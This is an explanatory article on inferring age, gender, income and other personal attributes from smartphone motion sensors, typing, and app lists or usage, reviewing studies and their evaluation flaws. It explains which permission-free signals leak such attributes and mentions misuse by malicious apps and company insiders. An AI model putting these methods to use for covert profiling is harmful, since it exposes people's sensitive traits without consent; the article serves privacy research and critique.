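# Inferring age, gender and other personal attributes from smartphone sensors and app use

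## What a phone records and how attributes are predicted from it

A smartphone records how its owner moves, types, calls and travels. A statistical model can use this record to estimate things the owner never entered into the phone, such as age, gender, income, marital status or education. These are demographic attributes, the characteristics statisticians use to describe a population. Some attributes are also sensitive, meaning that exposing them can lead to harm or unfair treatment, whether or not a law lists them as sensitive. Researchers have trained such models since about 2012, some hoping to measure society using existing data and others to warn people how much can be learned from their phones.

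Much of this subject depends on whether information was stated, recorded or inferred. A person who types a date of birth into a sign-up form has stated it. A phone that logs a banking app opened at 7.10 and a six-minute walk afterwards has recorded behavioural data, meaning records of what a person does with or near a phone. If a company then computes from a month of such logs that the owner is probably between 35 and 49, it has inferred an attribute. European data-protection regulators made the same distinctions in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016), which concern a person's right to obtain her data and take them to another service. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the regulators treat "observed" data such as search history and location as provided by the person, just like the contents of an online form, so the right covers them but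 not inferred data. Bird & Bird's *The Article 29 Working Party Issues Final Guidelines* gives an example of inferred data, a profile that a firm creates to assign a credit score.

Advertisers want to infer personal attributes from phone data so they can reach the people most likely to respond, and app makers want to adapt their products to each user. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) also describes data brokers, which gather personal data from many sources and sell the data or inferences drawn from them, and buyers who use the data to decide who is eligible for public benefits. Accuracy seems to matter less than one might expect, since a study by Neumann and colleagues, cited in that paper, found that major brokers averaged 24.4% accuracy on inferences involving gender and age brackets. Statisticians want to track gender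 gaps, migration and unemployment, among other things. Services that must keep children out want to estimate age without requiring an identity document, and social scientists want to know how behaviour varies with age, income or political views.

All of them could ask people directly, but a person who is asked knows that someone wants the information and can decline to answer, or lie. Inference gives people no such chance. It can also be run years later on logs that a company kept for some other reason, and it covers people who would never fill in a form. The result is a probability rather than the person's own answer, so someone the model misclassifies usually has no occasion to correct it.

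### The inputs and their permissions

Android and iOS both run each app in a sandbox, isolated from other apps and from most of the phone's data. A permission gives an app access to one kind of data. Google's *Permissions on Android* distinguishes install-time permissions, which the system grants automatically when the user installs the app, from runtime permissions, which the app must request from the user in a prompt. Android's prompt lets the user refuse, allow access once, or allow it from then on. The iOS prompt lets the user allow or refuse access (or, for location, allow it once) and shows a reason that the developer must supply. Neither system requires the developer to disclose in the prompt what a model might infer from the data.

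**Motion sensors.** The accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, including gravity, and the gyroscope measures rotation around the same axes. Apps on both Android and iOS can read these sensors and the magnetometer without asking the user (Perez, Mehrotra and Musolesi, 2026, *MarcoPolo*). Google caps the readings at 200 a second for apps built for Android 12 or later, unless the developer declares a further permission. Since Android 9, an app in the background receives no readings unless it runs a visible "foreground service". The cap does little to hide a person's gait, since people take only about two steps a second. Activity labels supplied by the phone are better protected than the raw readings. Apple requires a prompt before an app can learn whether the user is walking, running or in a vehicle, and Google added a similar prompt in Android 10, but an app that computes the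 same thing from raw acceleration needs no prompt. Google lists no new restriction on motion sensors among the changes in Android 17, the 2026 version.

**Touch and typing.** An app must receive touches on its own screen to work, so it can time keystrokes and trace swipes there without requesting permission. It cannot record typing in other apps. Apple holds keyboard statistics for the whole phone, counts of calls and messages, and the categories of apps used. Under its *Sensor & Usage Data & Privacy*, Apple releases these data only to health and wellness studies that an ethics committee has reviewed and the user has chosen to join.

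A phone's list of installed apps and its record of app use are separate inputs. Since Android 11, Google has by default hidden most of the list from apps built for that version or later, and an app distributed through Google's store needs the company's approval to see the full list. The record of use shows which apps the user opened and for how long. To share it with an app, the user must turn on access in the Settings app, which is more deliberate than tapping a prompt.

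**Calls and network traffic.** An Android app needs the user's consent to read the call log. The telephone operator needs no permission on the phone because it handles the calls and keeps its own records of who called whom, when and for how long. Android grants apps internet access at installation and, as the programming guide CodePath notes, never prompts the user about it. The app can access its own traffic, while the operator or the owner of the Wi-Fi network can see which servers the phone contacts, even when encryption hides the content.

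**Location** is behind a prompt on both systems, but an app can get some information about it from the magnetometer, which needs no prompt. Perez and colleagues recorded nearly 70 hours of magnetometer readings at 66 places of six types, then tested whether their models could recognise the type of a place that wasn't in the training data. The best accuracy was 40.5%, compared with about 16.7% for guessing, which is far too low to track anyone around a city.

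### From records to a prediction

Nearly all the research uses supervised learning, in which a model learns from people whose attribute is already known. In *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) followed the standard procedure with an unusually large group. A marketing company recruited 7,633 people in the United States and paid them to take part. Each answered a questionnaire that covered age, gender, income and education. These answers are the labels, the values that the model learns to predict, so the model also learns from any false answers. For one month, 5,008 of the participants let the researchers log their desktop web browsing. The other 2,625 installed a phone app that logged which websites they visited and which app was in the foreground, when and for how long.

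A model cannot use a raw log, so researchers turn it into features, which are numbers computed from the log. Kalimeri and colleagues built a table with a row for each participant and a column for each app or website, and each cell recorded how often that person used it. For motion data, researchers first cut the stream of readings into windows, often a few seconds long, and then compute features such as the variance of acceleration for each window.

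Next comes the classifier, the model that turns features into a prediction. Kalimeri and colleagues chose a random forest, which combines the outputs of several hundred decision trees. Logistic regression is simpler, and its arithmetic fits on a page. Take an invented user, Marta, and a model that estimates whether a person is under 35. The model multiplies each of her five features by a weight:

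| Feature | Marta's value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day in a photo-messaging app | 30 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Phone calls a day | 4 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| Typing speed, characters per second | 3.5 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Share of phone use after midnight | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Variance of acceleration while walking | 6 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The contributions add up to 2.20. The model also has a constant, here −1.40, which brings Marta's score z to 0.80. A score can be any number, so the last step squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

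p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.80)) ≈ 0.69

The model therefore gives Marta a 69% probability of being under 35 and, with the usual cut-off of 50%, puts her in the younger class. None of the five features determines the prediction alone. Her typing speed raises the probability, for example, while her phone calls lower it. If she deleted the photo-messaging app, her score would fall to −0.10 and the probability to about 47.5%, so the model would move her to the older class.

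Marta and the weights in the example are invented. In a real study, a computer finds the weights during training by searching for those that make the participants' actual labels as probable as possible. It does this by maximising the sum of log p over the participants who are under 35 plus the sum of log(1 − p) over the rest. If young people type fast in the training data, the weight on typing speed comes out positive without anyone having to program that relationship.

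The last step is to test the model. A model with enough features can do well on its training data by memorising the people in them, so the test should be participant-disjoint, meaning that nobody whose data trained the model appears in the test data. Kalimeri and colleagues divided their participants into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until each group had served once as the test. Researchers are more tempted to skip this separation with motion data, where one participant supplies hundreds or thousands of windows. If they split those windows at random between training and test, the model may recognise a participant's walk and assign the label it learned for that person, without having learned anything about age in general. Even a participant-disjoint test covers only people like the recruits, in the proportions recruited. For instance, 6.4% of those who shared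 phone data with Kalimeri and colleagues were 65 or older, against 19.2% of American adults.

### Measures of accuracy

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It is the most natural measure and often a misleading one. Suppose a sample contains 70 men and 30 women, and a "model" ignores the phone altogether and always answers "male":

| | Answer "male" | Answer "female" | Share correct |
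|---|---|---|---|
| 70 men | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| 30 women | 30 | 0 | 0% |

If 70 of 100 people belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class has an accuracy of 70%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares correct within each class, is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, which is also what random guessing would average. The gap is wider when the classes are more uneven. In the sample of Kalimeri and colleagues, 7.9% of participants smoked, so predicting that nobody smoked would give 92.1% accuracy but still 50% balanced accuracy.

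For this reason Kalimeri and colleagues reported the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model scores a random member of one class higher than a random member of the other. Say a model gives two men scores of 0.9 and 0.6 for being male, and two women 0.7 and 0.2. The man has the higher score in three of the four possible man-woman pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC does not depend on where the researcher puts the cut-off, and it is not inflated when one class is much larger than the other.

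Kalimeri and colleagues report AUCs as percentages, which are easy to misread as the share of participants classified correctly. Their AUC of 90% for gender means that, given a random man and a random woman, the model would rank the two correctly nine times in ten. The AUCs for smoking (64%), income (60%) and education (59%) were not very far above the 50% expected by chance.

Scores also depend on how many classes the researchers divide an attribute into, so they are hard to interpret without that number. For attributes with more than two values, Kalimeri and colleagues computed an AUC for each value against all the others and averaged them, giving larger classes more weight. They scored 71% for age in six brackets, but 86% when they predicted only whether a participant was under or over 49. Their score for political party rose from 60% with four options to 70% with only Democrats and Republicans.

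Some models predict age as a number instead of a bracket. Their accuracy is usually measured by the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and true age. If a model predicts 30, 39 and 50 for people aged 24, 41 and 60, it misses by 6, 2 and 10 years, and the mean absolute error is 6 years. An age model can ignore the phone data and give everybody the sample's median age, just as a gender model can always answer "male". Guessing 41 for all three people would produce an error of 12 years. In a sample of university students, who are nearly all close in age, guessing the median would produce an error of perhaps two years, so a model with an error of two years would be no better than one that ignored the phone data.

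## How movement, touch and typing reveal age and gender

A phone's motion depends on the body that carries it. Longer legs take longer steps, so a tall person usually takes fewer steps a minute than a short one walking at the same speed. Men are taller than women on average, and adults are taller than children, so the timing of steps alone carries some information about both gender and age. Ruhan, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Using Wearable Sensors for Sex Classification and Age Estimation from Walking Patterns*, analysed recordings of 744 people walking in Japan. The average time between steps was 467 milliseconds for male participants and 433 for female participants. (Studies of this kind use "sex" and "gender" more or less interchangeably and record only two values.)

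The two groups overlap heavily because individual times varied by about 72 milliseconds around each average. If the times followed bell curves, a rule that classified everyone above 450 milliseconds as male would be right only about 59% of the time. A useful model therefore has to combine many weak clues, as the invented model did for Marta.

Swami (2024), in *A Framework For Gait-Based User Demography Estimation Using Inertial Sensors*, trained a neural network to recognise gender from one second of walking. The network was right about 76% of the time. Swami then traced its predictions back to the individual sensor axes and found that sideways acceleration at the pelvis had the most influence, which fits earlier findings that women's hips tilt more from side to side.

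Strength and muscle control vary with age, which affects how people walk and handle a phone. Ruhan and colleagues found that children under ten took short, irregular steps and that their bodies swung more jerkily than adults'. In *Age Group Detection Using Smartphone Motion Sensors*, Davarci, Soysal and colleagues observed that children press the screen more weakly than adults but for longer. Children also grip the phone less firmly, so it takes longer to settle after a tap. Hand size presumably matters too, because it affects whether someone can hold the phone and tap it with the same hand.

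Muscles never hold a hand perfectly still, and this slight tremor moves the phone it is holding. Gharib, Cascone and Zizi (2026) suggest in *A-GE* that this involuntary motion carries information about age. Their direct evidence for the mechanism is weak. They recorded brain activity and motion simultaneously in six people and found an average correlation of about 0.19 between the two at 4 to 8 oscillations a second, so either signal accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other.

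The phone's position also matters. Ruhan and colleagues got better predictions from sensors at the sides of the waist than from one in the middle of the back, probably because the sides are closer to the moving legs. A phone in a handbag would record different data again, and a model trained on one position may fail on another.

### From raw readings to features

The accelerometer's three axes turn with the phone, so the same step produces different numbers if the phone is upside down in the pocket. One remedy is to keep only the overall strength of the acceleration, called its magnitude:

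a = √(x² + y² + z²)

The accelerometer in a phone lying still and flat reads about (0, 0, 1), in units of gravity. If someone tilts the phone, the reading might change to (0.6, 0, 0.8), but the magnitude is still 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. But magnitude does not distinguish sideways from forward motion, so it loses the most important clue for Swami's network.

Ruhan and colleagues split the readings into three-second windows that overlap by half. Each window covers six or seven steps. At 100 readings a second, it contains 300 readings from each of the six accelerometer and gyroscope axes, for a total of 1,800.

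Some features describe how the signal changes over time, such as its average, its spread and the interval between its peaks. If the magnitude peaks at 0.20, 0.66, 1.10 and 1.55 seconds, the average interval is (1.55 − 0.20) / 3 = 0.45 seconds, which is the time per step.

Other features describe rhythm. A Fourier transform breaks the signal down into regular oscillations and gives the power P(f) at each frequency f, a measure of how strongly the signal oscillates f times a second. Someone who takes a step every 0.45 seconds produces a peak at about 2.2 hertz, or 2.2 oscillations a second. Ruhan and colleagues computed how much of the total power lies in this slow range:

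share of power up to 3 Hz = (sum of P(f) from 0 to 3 Hz) / (sum of P(f) over all frequencies)

If the power up to 3 Hz is 42 and the total is 60, the share is 70%. This share was lower than average in children aged six to ten, whose walk is erratic. It held steady between the ages of 11 and 30, then fell gradually up to the age of 80, which the researchers attribute to slower and weaker strides. The share of forward acceleration power between 9 and 12 Hz helped infer gender. It was 6.5% for male participants and 4.5% for female participants, again with a wide spread in both groups.

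Ruhan and colleagues computed a large set of such features, kept the 30 most useful for each attribute and gave them to a classifier. The alternative is to feed the readings to a neural network, which learns features from them during training.

### The 2019 gait challenge

A public competition in 2019, the OU-ISIR challenge, tested both approaches on the same data. It was named after an institute at Osaka University that had collected walking data. The organisers, Ahad, Ngo and colleagues, describe the competition data in *Wearable Sensor-Based Gait Analysis for Age and Gender Estimation* (2020). The training data came from 745 visitors to an exhibition in Japan, aged 2 to 78, who each walked a short course wearing three motion sensors on a belt. The test data came from a separate group of 58 people, 11 of whom carried the sensors on a backpack instead. The organisers did not disclose which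 way the sensors were facing.

Ten teams submitted 67 solutions, 32 for gender and 35 for age. The best gender solution was wrong on 24.23% of the test recordings, and the best age solution had a mean absolute error of 5.39 years. Ahad and colleagues calculated that giving everybody the average answer from the training data, without using the sensor data, would produce an error of 32.47% for gender and 11.34 years for age.

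The gender result looks much less impressive against that baseline. Two-thirds of the test group were male, so a model that always predicted "male" did fairly well. Only nine of the 32 gender solutions beat it, and the winner beat it by about eight percentage points. The winner classified just one more of the 194 recordings correctly than the runner-up. The age results were much better. The winning error was less than half the baseline error, and seven of the ten teams beat the baseline with at least one solution.

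A team from KU Leuven in Belgium won both contests. Van hamme, Garofalo and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Age and Gender Prediction*, compared the seven methods it had entered:

| Method | Gender error | Mean age error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 hand-designed features, with software choosing the algorithm | 41.8% | 7.20 |
| Hidden Markov model, which treats walking as a sequence of states | 58.2% | 9.62 |
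| Neural network on raw readings | 39.7% | 12.30 |
| Neural network on vertical and horizontal acceleration, whole recording | 34.5% | 8.19 |
| The same, averaged over pieces of the recording | 33.0% | 8.19 |
| Image-recognition network on angles between readings | 24.2% | 5.39 |
| Combination of the other methods | 35.6% | 5.94 |
| *Baseline that ignores the sensors* | *32.5%* | *11.34* |

The hidden Markov model was better than its result here suggests, because the team made no prediction for some difficult recordings and the organisers counted those as errors. Even so, only one of the seven methods beat the baseline for gender.

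Most of the improvement seems to have come from dealing with the sensor's orientation. The network that received raw readings was worse than the baseline at predicting age. A similar network did much better when the team gave it vertical and horizontal acceleration instead. These can be computed whichever way the sensor faces, because the average reading over a few seconds points along gravity. The winning method compared each reading with an earlier one and a later one and computed the angle between the two differences. These angles stay the same when the sensor is turned, because all the readings rotate together. The team repeated this for several time gaps, arranged the angles as an image and analysed it with a convolutional network, a type of model common in photo recognition.

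### The 2025 study and its higher scores

Ruhan and colleagues reported much higher scores using belt-sensor recordings from the same Osaka collection. Their best model for gender was right 94% of the time, and their best model for age accounted for 83% of the variation in age (R² = 0.83). Accuracy for gender was highest in people aged 16 to 60, at 97%, and lowest in children up to ten, at 88%. For people over 60 it was 91%.

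These results are not comparable with those of the 2019 challenge, although the researchers present them as an improvement. Ruhan and colleagues used only level walking, with the sensors on a belt and their axes aligned. The way they split the data may matter even more. They had 9,056 windows from 744 people, about 12 each, and used 70% for training and 30% for testing, but did not state that they kept each person's windows together. A random split would have put nearly everyone in both sets, and some test windows would have shared half their readings with a training window. The best model for age was k-nearest neighbours, which averages the ages of the most similar training examples, so it would probably benefit greatly from this overlap.

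Prediction error can be much lower when the same people appear in both the training and test data. In an earlier study described by Van hamme and colleagues, Riaz and colleagues predicted the ages of 86 people from a sensor on the chest. Their root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 3.3 years when this overlap was allowed and 8.2 years when it was not. It is safer to treat the 2025 study's 94% as an upper limit until someone repeats the study with different people in the training and test data.

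### Step counts

Some apps hold only step counts, which are far less detailed than raw sensor readings. In *You Are How You Walk*, Surma, Rahman and colleagues (2023) tested whether step counts are enough to infer age and gender. They used data from 997 residents of a German city, aged 30 to 91, who had worn a sensor on the thigh for a week. The sensor recorded the number of steps in each 15-second period. No one's data was used for both training and testing.

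The best models predicted gender and whether a participant was under 55 with an average AUC of 0.78 each. The best age model used only the highest step count in each hour, which works because older people tend to walk more slowly. The AUC for education was 0.65, but much of that probably reflects age, since the more educated participants tended to be younger. A model trained to predict age predicted education almost as well, with an AUC of 0.637.

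Surma and colleagues tested many combinations of features and models, producing about 149,000 results, so some were bound to look good by luck. The best gender model had an AUC of 0.87 on the first split of the data. When the researchers reran the leading methods on five different splits, none averaged above 0.78 for gender. Predictions from phone data might be worse still, because a phone doesn't record the steps its owner takes without it.

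### Child or adult, from a few taps

People also reveal their age while sitting still. In 2017, Davarci and colleagues published a test using a simple Android game that recorded the phone's acceleration as players tapped balloons to burst them. The players were 100 children aged 3 to 11 and 100 people aged 12 to 50, whom the researchers counted as adults. Each tap pushes the phone down, holds it there briefly and lets it spring back. The features taken from these recordings included the height of the acceleration peak, the length of the touch and the amount of wobble afterwards.

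The best classifier correctly identified a player as a child or an adult from a single tap 85.3% of the time. With 30 taps from each player, the researchers classified 92.5% of the players correctly. They also tested an app running in the background, which had no access to touch data and had to detect taps from the accelerometer signal. Its accuracy was 89%. The players in the test seem to have been in the training data too, so accuracy for new players would probably be lower.

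Davarci and colleagues were considering malicious apps that could act normally while an adult was using the phone, then ask for permissions or payments once they detected a child. Android later limited background access to sensors, which makes this harder, but the limits do not affect an app that is open on the screen.

### A-GE and age checks from a phone in the hand

Gharib and colleagues want to use the same kind of signal to keep children out of services meant for older people. Their study of a system called A-GE is the most detailed test so far of age prediction from ordinary phone handling. All three authors work for Aerendir Mobile, the Californian company behind the system. A-GE analyses a few seconds of motion while someone holds the phone, and sends the app or website only a yes or no on whether the person has reached a minimum age. The user does not have to walk, show an identity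 document or take a photo.

The researchers developed the model with 273 people aged 4 to 83 and tested it on 359 others aged 4 to 69. The system discards windows of readings that are too still or too shaky, then computes features such as the spread, asymmetry and dominant frequency of the rest. A model of 300 decision trees turns these features into a probability. The company has not published the full list of features, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model exactly.

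A-GE was right 89% of the time with a minimum age of 16, a five-second window and 500 readings a second. Android gives apps a slower rate by default, but accuracy was still at least 87.7% at slower rates, including the 60 readings a second available to web pages. With a minimum age of 21, the same window and 500 readings a second, accuracy was about 77%.

Gharib and colleagues also report the best result they found at each minimum age after trying various window lengths, sampling rates and ways of combining windows:

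| Minimum age | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 14 | 95.2% |
| 15 | 94.6% |
| 16 | 93.8% |
| 17 | 91.7% |
| 18 | 91.6% |
| 19 | 87.0% |
| 20 | 86.2% |
| 21 | 82.9% |

The decline makes sense, since bodies change more in the early teens than around 20. However, Gharib and colleagues caution that the mix of participants on each side of the line also changes with the minimum age. Choosing the best of many settings also overstates the model's accuracy. The test group included 73 people under 16, so a test with equal numbers on both sides covers 146 people, and the difference between 89% and 93.8% is seven people.

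A bigger problem is that few participants were close to the cutoff age of 16. Of the 73 people under 16, 52 were under 14. The counts in the paper imply that only eight of the 359 people in the test group were 15, five were 16 and five were 17. A service with a minimum age of 16 mostly needs to tell a 15-year-old from a 17-year-old, but a model can score well on this test just by separating young children from adults.

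Accuracy also varied between groups. The researchers took 32 people from each combination of gender and age class, again with 16 as the minimum age:

| Group | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Girls under 16 | 96.9% | 84–99% |
| Women and girls 16 or over | 75.0% | 58–87% |
| Boys under 16 | 87.5% | 72–95% |
| Men and boys 16 or over | 90.6% | 76–97% |

A-GE wrongly classified eight of the 32 older female participants as under 16, compared with three of the 32 older male participants. This may be because the model relies partly on size or strength and so misclassifies smaller adults as children. But the intervals for the two groups are wide and overlap, so the difference could also be chance.

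Gharib and colleagues then used a separate model to predict gender from six seconds of handling, with 72.6% accuracy and an AUC of 0.807. That is close to the 76% accuracy of the winning entry in the gait challenge, although the test groups were different. A company that collected these readings for an age check could therefore also guess gender fairly well, so it matters that A-GE keeps the readings on the phone.

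Exact age was harder to predict. The mean absolute error was 8.53 years, and only 33.5% of estimates were within five years of the true age. The researchers ran this test on 273 people, which matches the size of the development group, not the held-out group. Handedness was barely detectable. A model that guessed which hand was holding the phone was right 56.8% of the time (AUC 0.614), and one that guessed whether it was the dominant hand was right 54.6% of the time (AUC 0.601). The first model may only have detected the angle at which people hold a phone in each hand.

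### Swipes and keystrokes

Swipes on the screen also carry some information about gender. Buriro, Akhtar and colleagues report in *Age, Gender and Operating-hand Estimation on Smart Mobile Devices* that Miguel-Hurtado and colleagues predicted gender with up to 78% accuracy from the swipes of 57 men and 59 women.

Typing also provides the timing of each key. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (Amin and Di Iorio, 2025) lists three common measurements. Hold time is how long a key stays down, up-down time is the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next, and down-down time is the interval between the two presses. If someone presses a key at 0 milliseconds, releases it at 90 and presses the next at 240, the three values are 90, 150 and 240 milliseconds.

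Buriro and colleagues used such timings from 150 people who had each typed numbers ten times on a tablet, as if entering a PIN. Their best accuracy was 82.8% for gender and 87.9% for age in three classes (under 20, 20 to 59, and 60 or over), and they predicted which hand people used with 95.5% accuracy. But they split the data at random by typing sample rather than by person, so a typical participant had about five entries in the training data and five in the test data. The model could therefore do well by recognising individual typists. The result for hands also depends on only 14 left-handed people, and the researchers added artificial samples to compensate for the small number. An earlier student project on phone typing, which they cite for comparison, reached only 60.3% for gender.

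*Demographic Group Prediction Based on Smart Device User Recognition Gestures* (Alharbi, 2017) combined typing, touch and acceleration data from 100 people to predict their age, gender and native language. It proposed using the predictions to fill in details that users withheld and to detect false ones they entered.

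## How app lists and app use reveal who the user is

The way people walk and type depends on their bodies, while their choice of apps depends on what they need, like and can afford. Apps therefore also give clues to marital status and income. Someone who uses a period tracker is very likely a woman, and someone who uses a dating app is probably single. But most people have no app this revealing, so a model has to combine many weaker clues.

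### From a list of apps to a probability

The table that Kalimeri and colleagues built has a row for each person and a column for each app. In the simplest version of such a table, a cell holds 1 if the person has the app and 0 otherwise. Nearly every cell holds 0. In *You Are What Apps You Use*, Malmi and Weber (2016) studied 3,760 people and 8,840 apps. The average person used about 83 of these apps, so fewer than 1% of the cells held a 1.

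Malmi and Weber analysed the table with logistic regression, as in Marta's example. Because every cell is 0 or 1, a person's score is simply the constant plus the weights, or coefficients, of the apps that person uses. In their gender model, positive coefficients point towards male and negative ones towards female:

| App | Coefficient | Users in the study | Gender of those users |
|---|---|---|---|
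| ESPN (sports news) | 0.81 | 150 | 85% male |
| Pinterest (collecting pictures and ideas) | −1.03 | 736 | 76% female |
| Period Tracker | −0.61 | 79 | 97% female |

Suppose someone uses ESPN and Pinterest and no other app that matters to the model. Malmi and Weber did not publish the model's constant, so this example assumes that it is zero. The score is then 0.81 − 1.03 = −0.22, and the probability that the person is male is

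p = 1 / (1 + e^0.22) ≈ 0.45

With ESPN alone, the probability would be 69%. With all three apps, the score falls to −0.83 and the probability to 30%.

That last figure is surprisingly high, given that 97% of the people who used the period tracker were women. If the model used only this app, its coefficient would need to be about −3.5 to match that share. The actual coefficient is probably smaller partly because the software penalises large ones, which stops a model with more apps than people from memorising the participants. An app with 79 users improves the fit too little to justify a large coefficient. The women who use it probably also use other apps that are popular with women, so the model spreads some of the weight to those apps. As a result, the model's prediction can be less certain than that of a person who spotted the period tracker in the same list.

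### From 218 users to 3,760

*Your Installed Apps Reveal Your Gender and More!* (2015), by Seneviratne, Seneviratne and colleagues, was apparently the first study to predict gender from installed apps alone. At the time, any developer could collect the list of apps on an Android phone or an iPhone without the owner's knowledge. The researchers recruited 131 men and 87 women, some of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant installed an Android app that uploaded their list of apps, then filled in a short questionnaire. Participants had about 40 apps each, and 4,167 different apps appeared across all the lists.

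Because there were so few people, the researchers summarised the app lists instead of giving every app its own column. They tried the number and total price of the apps, the share in each category of Google's store, whether the person had the apps with the most uneven gender split, and the words in the store's descriptions. Number and price were useless for prediction, although half the men had at least one paid app, compared with about 30% of the women. Descriptions were more helpful. "Decor" was more common in the descriptions of women's apps, and "network" was more common in the descriptions of men's apps.

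The model they judged best combined categories with description words and was right 69.8% of the time, with an AUC of 0.74. About 60% of the people in the test were men, so always answering "male" would have been only about ten percentage points less accurate. When the researchers repeated the test on five random splits of the participants, accuracy ranged from 63% to 75%. A study of this size can show that apps carry some information about gender but can't establish how much.

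Malmi and Weber had 17 times as many people. Verto Analytics, a market research company, had paid members of a panel in the United States to install an app that tracked which apps they used. The data covered apps used at least once during a month in 2015, which is not quite the same as the apps installed. The researchers reduced each attribute to two classes of equal size, so guessing would be right half the time:

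| Attribute | Classes | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male or female | 82.3% | 0.901 |
| Age | 18–32 or 33 and over | 77.1% | 0.850 |
| Race | White or non-white | 72.7% | 0.801 |
| Marital status | Married or single | 72.5% | 0.792 |
| Children | None or at least one | 63.5% | 0.688 |
| Household income | Up to $40,000 or more | 60.3% | 0.645 |

These scores are more trustworthy than many scores from motion data. Each person had only one row in the table, so nobody could be in both the training and test data.

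Accuracy varies widely between people. Malmi and Weber found that the model could predict gender with 97% accuracy for half of the users. Since its average accuracy was 82.3%, its accuracy for the other half must have been about 68%.

One app can also help predict several attributes. Pinterest pointed towards "married" as well as "female", and Snapchat was the strongest sign of being both under 33 and single. Young people are more likely to be single, so the marital-status model probably works partly by guessing age. For income, the fitness app Fitbit and the professional network LinkedIn pointed upwards, while an app called Job Search pointed downwards. These clues were weak. Even among the 205 LinkedIn users, only 66% were in the higher-income class. (Malmi and Weber put the dividing line at $40,000 in their results and at $50,000 in their list of revealing apps.)

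Most of the improvement over the earlier study seems to have come from having more participants. When Malmi and Weber repeatedly drew random groups of 174 people from their data, to match the size of Seneviratne and colleagues' balanced sample, accuracy for gender fell to an average of 68%. When they increased the training group from 100 people to 2,300, accuracy rose by more than ten points. So the same app list can reveal more about a person once a company has collected labels from more people.

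Accuracy also varies with the number of apps a person uses. Averaged across the six attributes, it was about ten points higher for people with 100 apps than for people with 20, but then began to fall. It was significantly lower for people with more than 150 apps than for those with 50 to 150 (p = 0.014). Malmi and Weber concluded that using a lot of apps increases privacy, but they compared different people rather than following the same people as they added apps. Those who open over 150 apps in a month may have unusually broad tastes, in which case installing another hundred apps would not necessarily make anyone else's attributes harder to infer.

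Malmi and Weber also tested whether a smaller table would do. They tried keeping only the most popular apps, counting the apps in each store category, and using singular value decomposition, which replaces the app columns with a smaller number of weighted mixtures of apps that tend to occur together. Every method lost some accuracy for gender:

| Input to the model | Number of columns | Accuracy for gender |
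|---|---|---|
| Every app | 8,840 | 82.3% |
| Mixtures of apps | 500 | 81.8% |
| Mixtures of apps | 48 | 76.9% |
| Number of apps in each store category | 48 | 74.6% |
| Only apps used by at least 10% of people | 125 | 73.6% |

Dropping the less popular apps lowered performance by almost nine points, so they were probably more than noise. A rare app doesn't help with most people but may reveal a lot about the few who use it. The period tracker, with 79 users among 3,760 people, would be among the first apps dropped. Malmi and Weber had already removed apps with fewer than ten users from the full table to protect participants' identities.

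### What use adds to presence

A table of ones and zeros doesn't distinguish an app that someone opened once by accident from one they open 50 times a day. Researchers with a record of use can replace each 1 with a count or a number of minutes, as Kalimeri and colleagues did with their American participants. They can also count each app's use separately for different periods of the day, so that playing a game at 11 in the morning and playing it at midnight become different clues.

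In *Investigating smartphone user differences in their application usage behaviors*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2019) examined the recently used apps of 106,672 Android users in China. They found that how often people used apps, at what times and for what purposes differed by gender, age and income. With the best set of features, their models predicted gender with 83.3% accuracy, age in four ranges with 69.9% and income in three levels with 71.4%.

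The gender result is only one point higher than Malmi and Weber's, despite 28 times as many people and more detailed data. Perhaps the app list already contains most of what apps reveal about gender, but the studies took place in different countries and are hard to compare. Income looks much more predictable in the Chinese study than in the American panel, where accuracy was 60% with only two classes. But Malmi and Weber used classes of equal size, and unevenly sized income groups may have inflated the Chinese figure.

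People also use apps in combination. Someone planning dinner with friends might open a messaging app, then restaurant reviews, a map and a taxi app. *Predicting Users' Gender and Age based on Mobile Tasks* (2022), a conference talk, treated such a group of apps as one task. Its model combined apps into tasks, then tasks into a description of the user, and this two-step structure improved the prediction of both gender and age. This is plausible because opening a map on the way to a restaurant suggests something different about the user than opening one on a delivery round, and a simple count of map use would not distinguish the two.

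*Predicting Sociodemographic Attributes from Mobile Usage Patterns* (2023) reports balanced accuracy of 86.2% for gender and 71.9% for education in a group of only 235 people. The study also predicted whether age and income fell above or below a threshold, and education was the hardest of the four attributes to predict. Seneviratne and colleagues had almost as many participants but reached only about 70% for gender. Usage data are richer than a list of installed apps, which may explain part of the gap, but with 235 people, chance could move the result by four or five points in either direction. The education result deserves particular caution because Kalimeri and colleagues had over ten times as many phone users and found education barely predictable.

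### Mini-app histories inside super-apps

Alipay and WeChat are super-apps, which contain many smaller programs, called mini-apps, for tasks such as ordering food, paying bills and hailing taxis. Android and iOS treat a super-app as one app, but the company that runs it can observe far more. Mini-apps run over the web and send a request to the company's servers whenever the user opens one or presses a button, and no permission prompt covers the record of these requests.

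Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Tell Your Secrets*, tested how much a super-app's record of mini-app use reveals about the user. Some of them work for Ant Group, Alipay's parent company. They were concerned about misuse by employees. Someone in advertising or lending, for example, might not be allowed to look up customers' personal details but could still see their mini-app history, because the company does not class it as sensitive. That employee could infer the missing details and sell them, or use them to charge wealthier customers more. Only about 6% of Alipay's users state their marital status or whether they own property, which gives an employee a reason to infer them. The researchers also read the privacy policies of 31 super-apps and found that only WeChat's mentioned the history of mini-apps used, and none mentioned button presses.

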